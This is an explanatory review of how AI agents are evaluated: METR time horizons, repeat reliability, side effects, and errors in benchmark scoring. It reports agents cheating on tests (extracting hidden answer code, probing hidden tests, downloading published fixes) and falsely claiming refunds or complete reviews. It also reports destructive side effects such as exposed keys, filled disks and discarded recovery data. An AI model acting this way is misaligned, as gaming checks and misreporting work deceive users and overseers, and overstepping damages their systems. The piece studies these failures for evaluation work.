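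When an agent completes most of the longest tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate where its success curve falls. The estimate then depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve and on the results for much shorter tasks. In its March 2026 note on modelling, METR recalculated the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 as if the agent had passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the agent's results were now strictly better. Its real failures on short tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so the curve reached 50% at a longer task length.

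The note tries other changes too.

| Change to the calculation | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 h |
| Treat every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 h |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Leave out the public tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Leave out the public tasks and adjust for errors in the human times | 5 h 20 min |

Leaving out the public tasks made such a difference almost entirely because of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. METR's suite includes five of them, and Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at one that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the result only shows how much a few tasks can matter.

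The adjustment for human times is more speculative. METR found that 80% of individual human timings were within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. Some of the longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, which would inflate the horizons of the best models. METR had to extrapolate to correct for this, and could not rule out any reduction in those horizons from zero to 60%.

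METR concludes that reasonable changes mostly lower the 50% horizons of recent models, but the horizons generally stay within the published ranges. It considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. "Several hours to a few days" therefore summarizes the evidence for Opus 4.6 better than "12 hours".

### GPT-5.6 Sol's three horizons

The next difficulty was deciding what counted as a success. In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids as cheating. In one task, the agent extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

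| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 h | 5–40 h |
| Discard the attempts | 71 h | 13–11,400 h |
| Count as success | Over 270 h | – |

Counting the attempts as failures assumes that the agent could not have done those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes assumes that it could, and gives a horizon at least nine times as long as the longest task in the suite, which is an extrapolation with little evidence behind it. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The top of the resulting range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

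METR did not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. The lowest figure seems the most relevant to someone deciding whether to use the agent, since a person who asked for working software and received a trick did not get what they wanted. That figure may still underestimate what the agent could do under stricter instructions, since METR notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

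### Later models and the November update

METR's assessments of later Claude models relied more on other evidence. In June 2026 METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model completed some that every public model METR had previously tested had failed, and METR could not find an upper limit to its abilities. The model still misread some detailed instructions, and it prioritised results and information poorly in an open-ended research task. METR considered the model's advance roughly in line with the existing trend.

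That September, METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly from information provided by Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran a few tests of its own. In its November summary, METR called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. Much of the evidence was a strong performance on a single task, a version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. A result like this can show that one model is better than another, but it can't be converted into hours of human work.

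*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presented METR's next major update on 20 November, which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, presumably at the usual 50% success rate. It also gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days), between the two doubling times METR calculated in January for the periods since 2023 and since 2024.

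The models did less well on the open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes one task in which models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of these tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, which has made it easier to train models for coding and mathematics than for judgment.

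### Horizons for computer use and other work

In July 2025, METR compared time horizons on nine benchmarks covering scientific reasoning, mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving. Horizons were growing at broadly similar rates, close to the original doubling time of seven months, but their lengths differed greatly. Computer-use tasks had much shorter horizons than software tasks.

In OSWorld results from the same month, the best verified agent completed 53% of the tasks, and people took a median of just under two minutes per task. That would put the agent's 50% horizon at roughly two minutes, whereas o3, the model it used, had a horizon of about two hours on METR's software tasks. The comparison is crude because OSWorld's tasks vary in length and its human testers were different from METR's, but these details can't explain a sixtyfold difference.

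Agents now do far better on short desktop tasks, but the gap seems to persist on longer ones. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% of the tasks in Anthropic's modified version of *OSWORLD 2.0*, where the median task length is about 1.6 hours. If longer tasks are harder for it, its 50% horizon on this benchmark is probably somewhat below 1.6 hours, a small fraction of the working week reported for the best models on METR's suite.

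Some of this gap arises because *OSWORLD 2.0* is a stricter and different kind of test. Its tasks have many checkpoints and often depend on unstated facts, whereas METR designs its tasks so that agents have everything they need from the start. The longer horizon is therefore better evidence of how agents handle a well-described programming job than of how they would handle an expense claim. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

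### Objections to the metric

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that people read too much into results from unrealistic tasks. METR largely accepts that its tasks are cleaner than real work. The original paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and in later research they scored substantially lower when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. For example, a program might pass every test but be too badly organised for anyone else to maintain. METR says it never meant the metric to show how much of a job AI can do. In January 2026 one of the paper's main authors wrote, in notes that METR published, that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support.

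*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares a benchmark-based estimate with data on how staff use AI inside OpenAI and Google. Naam converted a composite benchmark score into METR's units and estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work, which implies a horizon of about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's, which implies about nine minutes.

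The conversion makes the contrast look larger than it does in METR's own measurements. METR's fitted curve for Opus 4.6, an older model, gave an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, roughly six times OpenAI's figure. Some staff requests may also have been impossible for anyone to complete, which would shorten the horizon without showing a lack of skill. Even so, a sixfold gap is large, and we would expect a gap in this direction if real work is messier than METR's tasks.

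Other critics focus on the number and kind of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range that mattered most for the models of 2025, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Most were cybersecurity exercises and machine-learning problems, which AI companies specifically train their models to do. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private, which makes it harder for companies to train on them. But companies can still train on similar problems, so a model's horizon could grow faster than its ability at other work.

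*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* called for tasks lasting from 16 hours to five days and asked why METR had added so few. Cost is part of the difficulty, since paying three people $100 an hour to complete a 40-hour task would cost $12,000, and some of them might give up. The November update at least partly meets the request for longer tasks. The post also objected that METR didn't test Claude Code or Codex, the harnesses that many programmers use. METR now lists both among the harnesses it may choose for an evaluation.

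Equal steps on METR's scale may also not be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems without assuming that tasks get steadily harder as the logarithm of human time rises. For AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the growth between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in this easier range, so the chart may exaggerate how much models improved in those two years compared with later.

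The doubling time seems less sensitive to errors in the human times than the horizons themselves. METR ignores the times of people who failed. If two of three testers give up on a task, it is probably harder than the third person's time suggests. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for these failures and found horizons 28% to 47% longer, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense, because an error that makes every horizon 30% too short doesn't affect how quickly horizons grow. An error that varied with task length could still change the trend. For example, if METR had given the hardest tasks to its best testers, those tasks would look too short.

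Long-range forecasts are much less secure. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth patterns to the data and found that all four fit equally well. The horizon would reach 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033 if the doubling time stays constant, but could reach it as early as July 2028 if the doubling time keeps shrinking. In March 2025, METR had found that constant doubling fitted better than one kind of accelerating growth, but that analysis ended before the recent speed-up.

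The same post argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because the calculation ignores how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. METR's March note gives some reason to doubt this. One of its alternative methods averages Opus 4.6's results on easy and hard tasks of similar length, without assuming any overall shape for the curve. By this method, the model's success rate falls to 80% at a little over an hour, almost exactly the same length the logistic curve gives.

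## Whether an agent that succeeds once will succeed again

An agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts may fail at the same quarter of its tasks every week, or at a different quarter each week. The first kind is much easier to work with, because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it. The completion rate from one run of a benchmark doesn't show which kind an agent is.

### Counting repeated successes

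Testers who run each task several times can also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all *k* succeed.

To estimate pass^k, a tester runs the task *n* times, where *n* is at least *k*, and counts the successes, *c*. The estimate is C(*c*,*k*)/C(*n*,*k*), where C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight, and 15 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. The estimated success rate for a single attempt is 75%. The estimate of pass@4 is 100%, because only two runs failed, so any four include a success.

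Raising 75% to the fourth power is simpler and gives 32%, but this method's answers are too high on average. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of success has a true pass^2 of 25%. If a tester runs it twice, it succeeds both times in a quarter of cases and once in half of them. Squaring the observed success rate gives 100% in the first case and 25% in the second, while the formula gives 100% and zero. Both methods give zero when the agent fails twice, so squaring averages 37.5% and the formula averages the correct 25%.

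Pass@k suits work where failed attempts matter little and successes are easy to spot. For example, a programmer can ask for four versions of a function and keep one that passes the tests. Pass^k suits work where every attempt has consequences, such as answering customers or paying suppliers. Four attempts at an expense claim could leave an employer with four claims, and someone would have to read them all to find the right one.

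### Two kinds of unreliability

GPT-5 had mixed results on only about a third of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, and always passed or always failed the others. The table compares an agent like this with two imaginary ones that have the same average success rate, assuming a 50% chance of success on each mixed task.

| Agent | One attempt | Pass@4 | Pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always completes half the tasks and never the others | 50% | 50% | 50% |
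| A third always, a third never, a third half the time | 50% | 65% | 35% |
| Even chance on every task | 50% | 94% | 6% |

GPT-5's results include some tasks that the agent can't do and others that it can do but not reliably. Trying again helps only with the second group. An agent that "always" completed a task in testing may still fail it later, because an agent with a 90% chance of success on each run would pass all six of METR's usual runs more than half the time.

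Models can differ greatly in how many of their failures are on tasks they never solve, rather than tasks they solve only some of the time. In SRE-Bench, models work out what a program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in a single attempt and 68.7% within four attempts, while GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% and 99.2%. If the single-attempt figures are averages over the same four attempts, about 70% of Sol's failures were on tasks it did not solve in any of the four, compared with about 7% of Astra's.

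Nearly all of Astra's failures were therefore on tasks it could sometimes do. Its pass^4 must lie between 54% and 84%, depending on how the failures are spread across tasks. A security researcher who needs one working answer would consider this test almost solved, but someone who needs the right answer every time would not.

### Tau-bench and its successors

Pass^k comes from tau-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents. A simulated customer asks for something like an earlier flight, and the agent has to look up records, follow the company's rules and make the change. The grader compares the final database with the correct one.

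Tau-bench now has two successors, tau2-bench and tau3-bench. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) collected 9,876 attempts from the public tau2-bench leaderboard, made by models from eight families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents succeeded in 78% of airline attempts, 78% of retail attempts and 89% of telephone service attempts.

These are averages over single attempts, but they limit what pass^4 could be. The agents would handle the same request correctly four times in a row in 37% of cases if every airline task were equally hard for every model, and in 78% if each model always passed some tasks and always failed the others. An airline can't tell from a single success rate where its own agent falls in this range. All these models are at least a generation old, so current ones would probably do better.

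### Accuracy and reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026), is the broadest study of the subject so far. The researchers borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs. Robustness is whether the agent still succeeds despite small changes and technical faults. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results, and safety is how rarely it breaks rules and how minor the violations are.

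Researchers tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model made five attempts at each of 26 tau-bench airline tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, which asks questions that require web browsing and reading files. Where possible, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words, but the results still varied. Tiny rounding differences, which depend on how busy the servers are, can change what a model writes.

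Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the scores. All measures except accuracy run from 0 to 1, and the overall score excludes safety.

| Measure | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent | Most reliable agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% | 74.6% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
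| Safety | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents became only slightly more reliable over two years in which their accuracy rose rapidly. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models before them.

The conclusion seems right about consistency, but the overall comparison between reliability and accuracy is weaker than it looks. The two are on different scales, and an agent can score well on parts of the reliability scale even if it performs badly. If an agent succeeds at a task with frequency *p*, its outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>, which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 on this measure, while one with 50.3% accuracy scored 0.55. An agent that goes from failing almost always to succeeding about half the time will therefore look less consistent,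 so reliability was bound to lag behind accuracy during part of the improvement.

Predictability has the opposite problem, because it tends to rise with accuracy. An agent that claimed to be 100% certain of every answer would get a predictability score equal to its accuracy. The most accurate agent's predictability score was 0.81, hardly higher than its accuracy.

The individual measures are more informative. The most accurate agent scored 0.85 for outcome consistency. With five runs per task, this means it succeeded in some runs and failed in others on roughly 16% to 23% of tasks. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can do a task in more ways and so vary more.

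Another measure, AUROC, shows whether an agent is more confident when it is right. It is the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The 15 agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75, and the most accurate one scored 0.54. Newer models are better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but this doesn't help a user decide which results to check.

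### Small changes in wording and tools

To test robustness to wording, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each request in five ways, with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments of real users. For example, "According to the most recent census data available" became "latest census pls". Across the 15 agents, accuracy on the rewritten requests was 76% to 96% of accuracy on the originals. For the six most reliable agents, it was 84% to 95%.

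This is a smaller loss than in PersonaCUABench, where every model lost more than a quarter of its score. The simulated users in that test sometimes left out requirements or added conditions, whereas the Princeton rewrites were supposed to keep every detail. Missing or altered information probably explains part of the difference, though the two tests also used different tasks and models. Rewording hurt performance more on GAIA than on tau-bench, perhaps because a customer-service agent has only a few possible actions, while a slightly different reading of a research question can lead to a very different search.

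Changes to tools had less effect. The researchers renamed fields, so that "flight_number" became "flightNumber", and changed times from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". The ratios for these changes ranged from 0.82 to 1.00, and were at least 0.94 for the six most reliable agents.

The researchers also triggered faults, such as timeouts, in 20% of tool calls. Most agents were hardly affected, but they may have had few faults to handle. According to the outline of the researchers' code, the testing software retried a failed call up to three times, with a rising chance of success, so a fault would reach the agent in only about 2% of calls.

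The agents in these tests called tools by name and didn't have to find controls on a screen, so the results don't show whether an agent can cope when a button moves. The closest evidence on layout is MiniMax M3's especially low score on the OSWorld-Pro tasks with unfamiliar Linux versions and desktop layouts, though those tasks may have been harder in other ways. Rabanser and colleagues also left out deliberate attacks, such as instructions that someone plants in a web page to take control of an agent. These are a separate threat to reliability.

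### Harm from failures and from successes

A pass rate counts every failure equally, although a refund that never arrives is easier to fix than a deleted database. Rabanser and colleagues therefore kept safety out of their overall score, since a good average could hide a rare disaster. On tau-bench, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The most reliable agent broke no rules in 98% of tasks across the two benchmarks. At that rate, about 200 of every 10,000 requests would involve a violation, though most would probably be minor. GPT-4o, an older model, judged the violations and may have missed some or flagged harmless actions.

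A passing result doesn't rule out such problems either. Advani cites a study by Cao and colleagues (2026), which found that 27% to 78% of the successes reported on tau-bench involved a breach of procedure, such as skipping a required check.

*OSWORLD 2.0* added eight checks for side effects to a subset of its tasks, to find damage that its ordinary graders would miss. The side effects included exposed passwords or keys, damaged documents, excessive disk use and loosened security settings. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to finish a machine-learning project and upload the code to GitLab, a site for storing and sharing code. At step 36 it displayed a file of credentials and dismissed them as irrelevant. At step 56 it read a program with a secret key written into it. At step 391 it saw this program in the uploaded project and took it as a sign that the work was complete. The agent received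 full marks. The key was a fake planted for the test, but a real one could have let a stranger use the owner's account.

Another agent noticed that the computer had only about 398 MB of disk space left, then downloaded 372 MB of audio files for a mixing task and filled the disk. GPT-5.5, the agent that kept forcing LibreOffice to close, used a command that closes every LibreOffice window, and then discarded the recovery data. On a real computer, this could have destroyed someone's unsaved work in other files.

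These cases show how an agent can cause damage while making progress, but not how often this happens. Counts do exist for bypassing the visible interface, which Opus 4.7 did in 45 of the 108 tasks and GPT-5.5 did in 27. Most of the difference came from changes to the system itself, which Opus 4.7 made in 35 tasks and GPT-5.5 made in six. GPT-5.5 relies much more on code, so a preference for code is evidently a poor guide to how far an agent will overstep.

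Newer models seem considerably safer. OpenAI has an internal benchmark of computer-use tasks it chose because they tend to provoke misbehaviour. A lower score means fewer unwanted outcomes.

| Model | Model and basic harness | With Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |

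Auto-review is a safeguard in Codex that can refuse an action the agent proposes. It removed about four-fifths of Sol's unwanted outcomes, so people who used Sol in Codex already faced a much lower risk than 22.0%. For the first column, OpenAI ran every model in the same simple harness and turned off the usual requests for confirmation.

The drop from 22.0% to 2.4% is good evidence that OpenAI's training made a difference on this kind of task. The comparison with Claude is less reliable, because OpenAI wrote the test and could use it while developing its own models, and because the providers' safeguards still differed. The tasks are deliberately provocative, so the scores don't predict how often an agent would cause harm in ordinary office work, where agents have made unauthorised purchases and deleted a company's live database.

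### Wrong reports that the work is done

A failure does more harm when the agent reports success, because the user then has no reason to check. Advani examined the last message in 1,730 failed attempts on tau2-bench. In 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail ones, the agent told the customer that it had done something it hadn't, such as issuing a refund. Such false claims appeared in about one in ten of all airline and retail conversations, including the successful ones.

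In the telephone-service tasks, only 3% of failures were of this kind. The customer in these tasks can also operate the phone and see whether it works, which may stop an agent from declaring success too early. This explanation is plausible, but the tasks differ from the others in other ways too, and no other part of the benchmark gives the customer this role.

Advani sorted the messages by searching for phrases such as "successfully" and "I'm unable to". Human judgments of 200 messages matched the results of this method in 91.5% of cases, so the broad pattern is probably sound.

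Newer models also give misleading reports on long reviews. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing collections of files, for example to find security problems in a billing program. The files fitted easily within what the models could read, and the instructions asked each agent to explain what its review had covered. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 reviews. The table shows how five of the models reported their work, in 100 reviews each.

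| Model | Read from every file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention the gap | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

Across all 12 models, 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading, either because the agent claimed to have read everything or because it didn't say that it hadn't. These misleading reviews made up 55% of all reviews. Grok-4.6 made few false claims but still misled, because it usually didn't mention that its reading was incomplete.

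Skipping a file is sometimes reasonable, since a good reviewer may search for just the relevant parts. But the researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that read from every file. Requiring agents to share the work with other agents improved coverage, but most of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading.

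Agents sometimes make false reports because they checked the wrong thing. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classified several hundred inaccurate claims and found that 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". The test results were genuine, but the tests didn't cover the upload. The agent had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the request it was meant to update hadn't changed.

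Computer-use agents also tend to stop too soon. *OSWORLD 2.0* labels between 75% and 83% of attempts by four models as ending with important work undone, doubts unresolved or the result insufficiently checked. This category is broader than false reporting, since an agent can stop early and admit it. GPT-5.5 fell short on 94 of the 108 tasks but was stopped by a step or time limit on only one, so it could nearly always have continued.

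GPT-6 Astra may be more honest than Sol. OpenAI reports a rate of 4.2% for Astra on an internal test of misleading claims, compared with 12.2% for Sol. But the test covers claims about what the model can do, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of its reports of what it has done.

A second AI model may miss these errors if it sees only the agent's record. Advani tested whether five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3-mini, could tell false successes from real ones on tau2-bench. None scored above 0.65 on AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing, even with the full task specification. They tended to accept a claim of success when the agent's closing message was confident. A simple statistical program based on the agent's choice of words scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen before. Current models might do better than those five, and the program might do worse on an agent with a different writing style.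 Checking the company's database for the payment would be a safer way to confirm a refund.

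## Errors in the scores themselves

A benchmark can also be wrong about whether an agent succeeded. One OSWorld task depends on the battery percentage, but the simulated computer has no battery information, so no agent can pass. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* divides scoring into four stages (the task, the recorded trajectory, the grader and the summary figure), and errors can occur at every stage.

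### From the task to the summary figure

Unlike the battery task, which was impossible from the start, tasks on live websites can become impossible later. In AssistantBench, a test of web research, an agent looking for a restaurant got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that blocks automated visitors) from another, and the benchmark recorded this as an ordinary failure.

Anyone who wants to check a verdict has to rely on the recorded trajectory. Two AI models reviewed 150 recorded failures for the same paper, first with screenshots and then without. Without screenshots, one model changed 12 verdicts and the other 13. The number of grader errors found fell from 14 to 8 for one model and from 10 to 6 for the other.

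Graders can reject correct work and accept work that was never done. On WebArena, an agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the grader marked the answer wrong. *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves three tasks out of a Windows benchmark because the grader passes them before the agent has done anything. The harness can also interfere with the grader. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a programming benchmark, two harnesses gave the agent a different version of a program than the grader used, which crashed the grader in 13 attempts.

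A summary score does not always show which tasks it covers. The public leaderboard for *OSWORLD 2.0* gives Claude Opus 5 a strict completion rate of 44.33% at its highest reasoning setting. The benchmark has 108 tasks, and no whole number of tasks out of 108 gives that percentage. 43 out of 97 does, so the run probably left 11 tasks without a score. The rate over all 108 tasks would be 39.8% if the agent failed those 11 and 50% if it completed them.

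### Correct work marked as failure

The 150 trajectories came from five benchmarks, which had marked all of them as failures. Two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every case where the two AI models disagreed. The final labels were 122 genuine failures, 16 grader errors, 7 broken tasks and 5 unclear cases. Counting grader errors and broken tasks, the benchmarks' verdicts were wrong in 15.3% of cases, with a 95% range of 10.4% to 22.0%.

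| Benchmark | Failures checked | Grader errors | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

Suppose a benchmark reports a success rate of *s* and its failures contain the same shares of errors. We can count the grader errors (10.7% of failures) as successes and drop the broken tasks (4.7%) from the test. The corrected rate is then

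(*s* + 0.107(1 − *s*)) / (1 − 0.047(1 − *s*)).

A reported 20% becomes about 30%, 50% becomes 57% and 80% becomes 83%.

These corrections are only illustrative, because the audit did not check any successes. Some passes are presumably wrong too. At a reported success rate of 80%, wrong passes would cancel out the grader errors among the failures if they made up only 2.7% of all passes. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than the reported one.

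The share of verdicts that are wrong probably also changes as agents improve. If 5% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible, they make up a tenth of the failures of an agent that scores 50%, but half the failures of one that scores 90%. The web trajectories in the audit come from a collection published in 2025, so the audit may understate the problem for today's best agents.

Reviewers also disagreed about what counts as success. On the 104 cases that everyone reviewed, one of the AI models considered 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, the lowest share, and one of the human groups considered 20.2% wrong, the highest. This set deliberately included the disputed cases, so disagreement would be lower in an ordinary sample.

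### Credit for work not done

Agents can also get credit for tasks they haven't done. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an AI tool that looks for ways to score well on a benchmark without doing the tasks. It found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks, including OSWorld and WebArena, and got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving a single task. After three rounds of repairs to the benchmarks, it could no longer cheat on OSWorld or WebArena.

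That experiment shows what an agent could get away with if it tried to cheat, but not how often agents do so. Reported rates vary widely. The same paper cites a programming model, IQuest-Coder-V1, that scored 81.4% on the benchmark SWE-bench but had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the project's stored history. Without those answers, it would have scored about 61%. By contrast, *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for office-style work, reports a check of 4,352 trajectories that confirmed only four cases of cheating, all on one flawed task. The check relied partly on warning signs such as a high score for little work, so it could have missed subtler cases.

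An agent with internet access may look up the answer instead of solving the problem. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, gave models programming problems based on real bugs in public software. In early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded these runs and blocked internet access.

Testers can record every page the agent visits and check whether any of them contained the benchmark's answers. Blocking the internet would be a poor solution for many computer-use tasks, because looking up how to use a menu is a normal part of the work and some tasks require a live website. Checking the pages matters for OSWorld because many of its tasks came from public forums and tutorials. Epoch AI rates OSWorld's risk of contamination, meaning that a model has already been exposed to the tasks or answers, as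 medium.

Training on similar tasks can also raise a score, even if the model never sees the test. Zhou and colleagues wrote 1,722 practice tasks that cover the same operations as OSWorld but use different files. Training on the LibreOffice ones raised a small model's score on OSWorld's LibreOffice tasks from 32.8% to 38.6%. This is real learning, but Zhou and colleagues point out that it doesn't show the model would do better in other programs. They also made 707 tasks by changing the requests in OSWorld's own tasks, but advise against training on these because the model would become too specialised in the test. A company could therefore truthfully say it never trained on a benchmark, even if training on very similar tasks had raised its model's score.

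*WeaveBench* (2026) gives the clearest estimate of undeserved credit in computer use. Its tasks are long and combine on-screen work with coding. One AI judge saw only the finished files, while a second also saw how the agent had produced them and checked for cheating. GPT-5.5 passed 53.5% of tasks according to the first judge and 33.3% according to the second. Across four GPT models, the second judge's pass rates were 10.3 to 20.2 points lower. The paper calls these gaps lower bounds, because every agent was told not to fabricate results and could admit failure without penalty. But the second judge may have rejected some honest work, in which case the gaps would overstate the cheating.

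### How accurate AI judges are

*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI judges can tell success from failure on long tasks. Professional annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one without using AI. A recording paired with its own instruction serves as an example of success, while the same recording paired with the other instruction serves as an example of failure in which all the work looks competent but doesn't meet the request.

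The benchmark has 1,373 pairs of instructions and trajectories, of which 523 are successes and 850 are failures. The trajectories come from 166 hours of recordings on Windows, macOS and Linux, and the median one has 121 steps. In one pair, the instruction is to make a logo with a triangle, but the person draws a pentagon and then colours and exports it correctly. Qwen 3.6 27B classified 98.9% of both the successes and the failures as successful when it was given the trajectories without any instruction.

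People also found it hard to decide what counts as success. Reviewers excluded 327 of the 850 correctly matched recordings because they couldn't resolve their doubts about them.

The table shows results on the 528 hardest cases. "With tools" means the judge could search the record and open screenshots as needed. The last column gives the calculated success rate each judge would report for an agent that actually completes 40% of its tasks.

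| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Average of the two | Reported rate if the true rate is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, without tools | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5, without tools | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% | 34% |

A judge that guessed would average 50% accuracy. Opus 4.7 and Qwen have almost the same average accuracy, but they would score the same agent 16 points apart. Changing a benchmark's judge can therefore change every agent's score, and readers could not tell this from the judge's overall accuracy alone.

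Tools helped GPT-5.5 but not Qwen 3.6 27B, whose average fell to 70.4%. All the judges especially struggled with side effects. In one case, the person did the requested work but posted the update to a staff-wide channel. Opus 4.7 accepted this, but GPT-5.5 rejected it.

The judges would probably do better on ordinary agent failures. Lù and colleagues chose the hardest cases, the ones that three other models often got wrong, and the four judges in the table averaged 84% to 96% on the remaining 683. The swapped instructions also produce near misses, whereas real agents often fail more obviously, for example by getting stuck. The judges saw only screenshots and a log of actions, and a judge has an easier job if it can open the saved file and answer a specific question about it. *OSWORLD 2.0* uses this approach to mostly avoid depending on a judge's overall impression.

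### Harness, effort and number of attempts

Even with a perfect grader, the same model can score differently depending on how testers run it. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) points out that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code. The paper argues that changing the harness often matters more than the improvements of 2 to 4 points that researchers report for new models.

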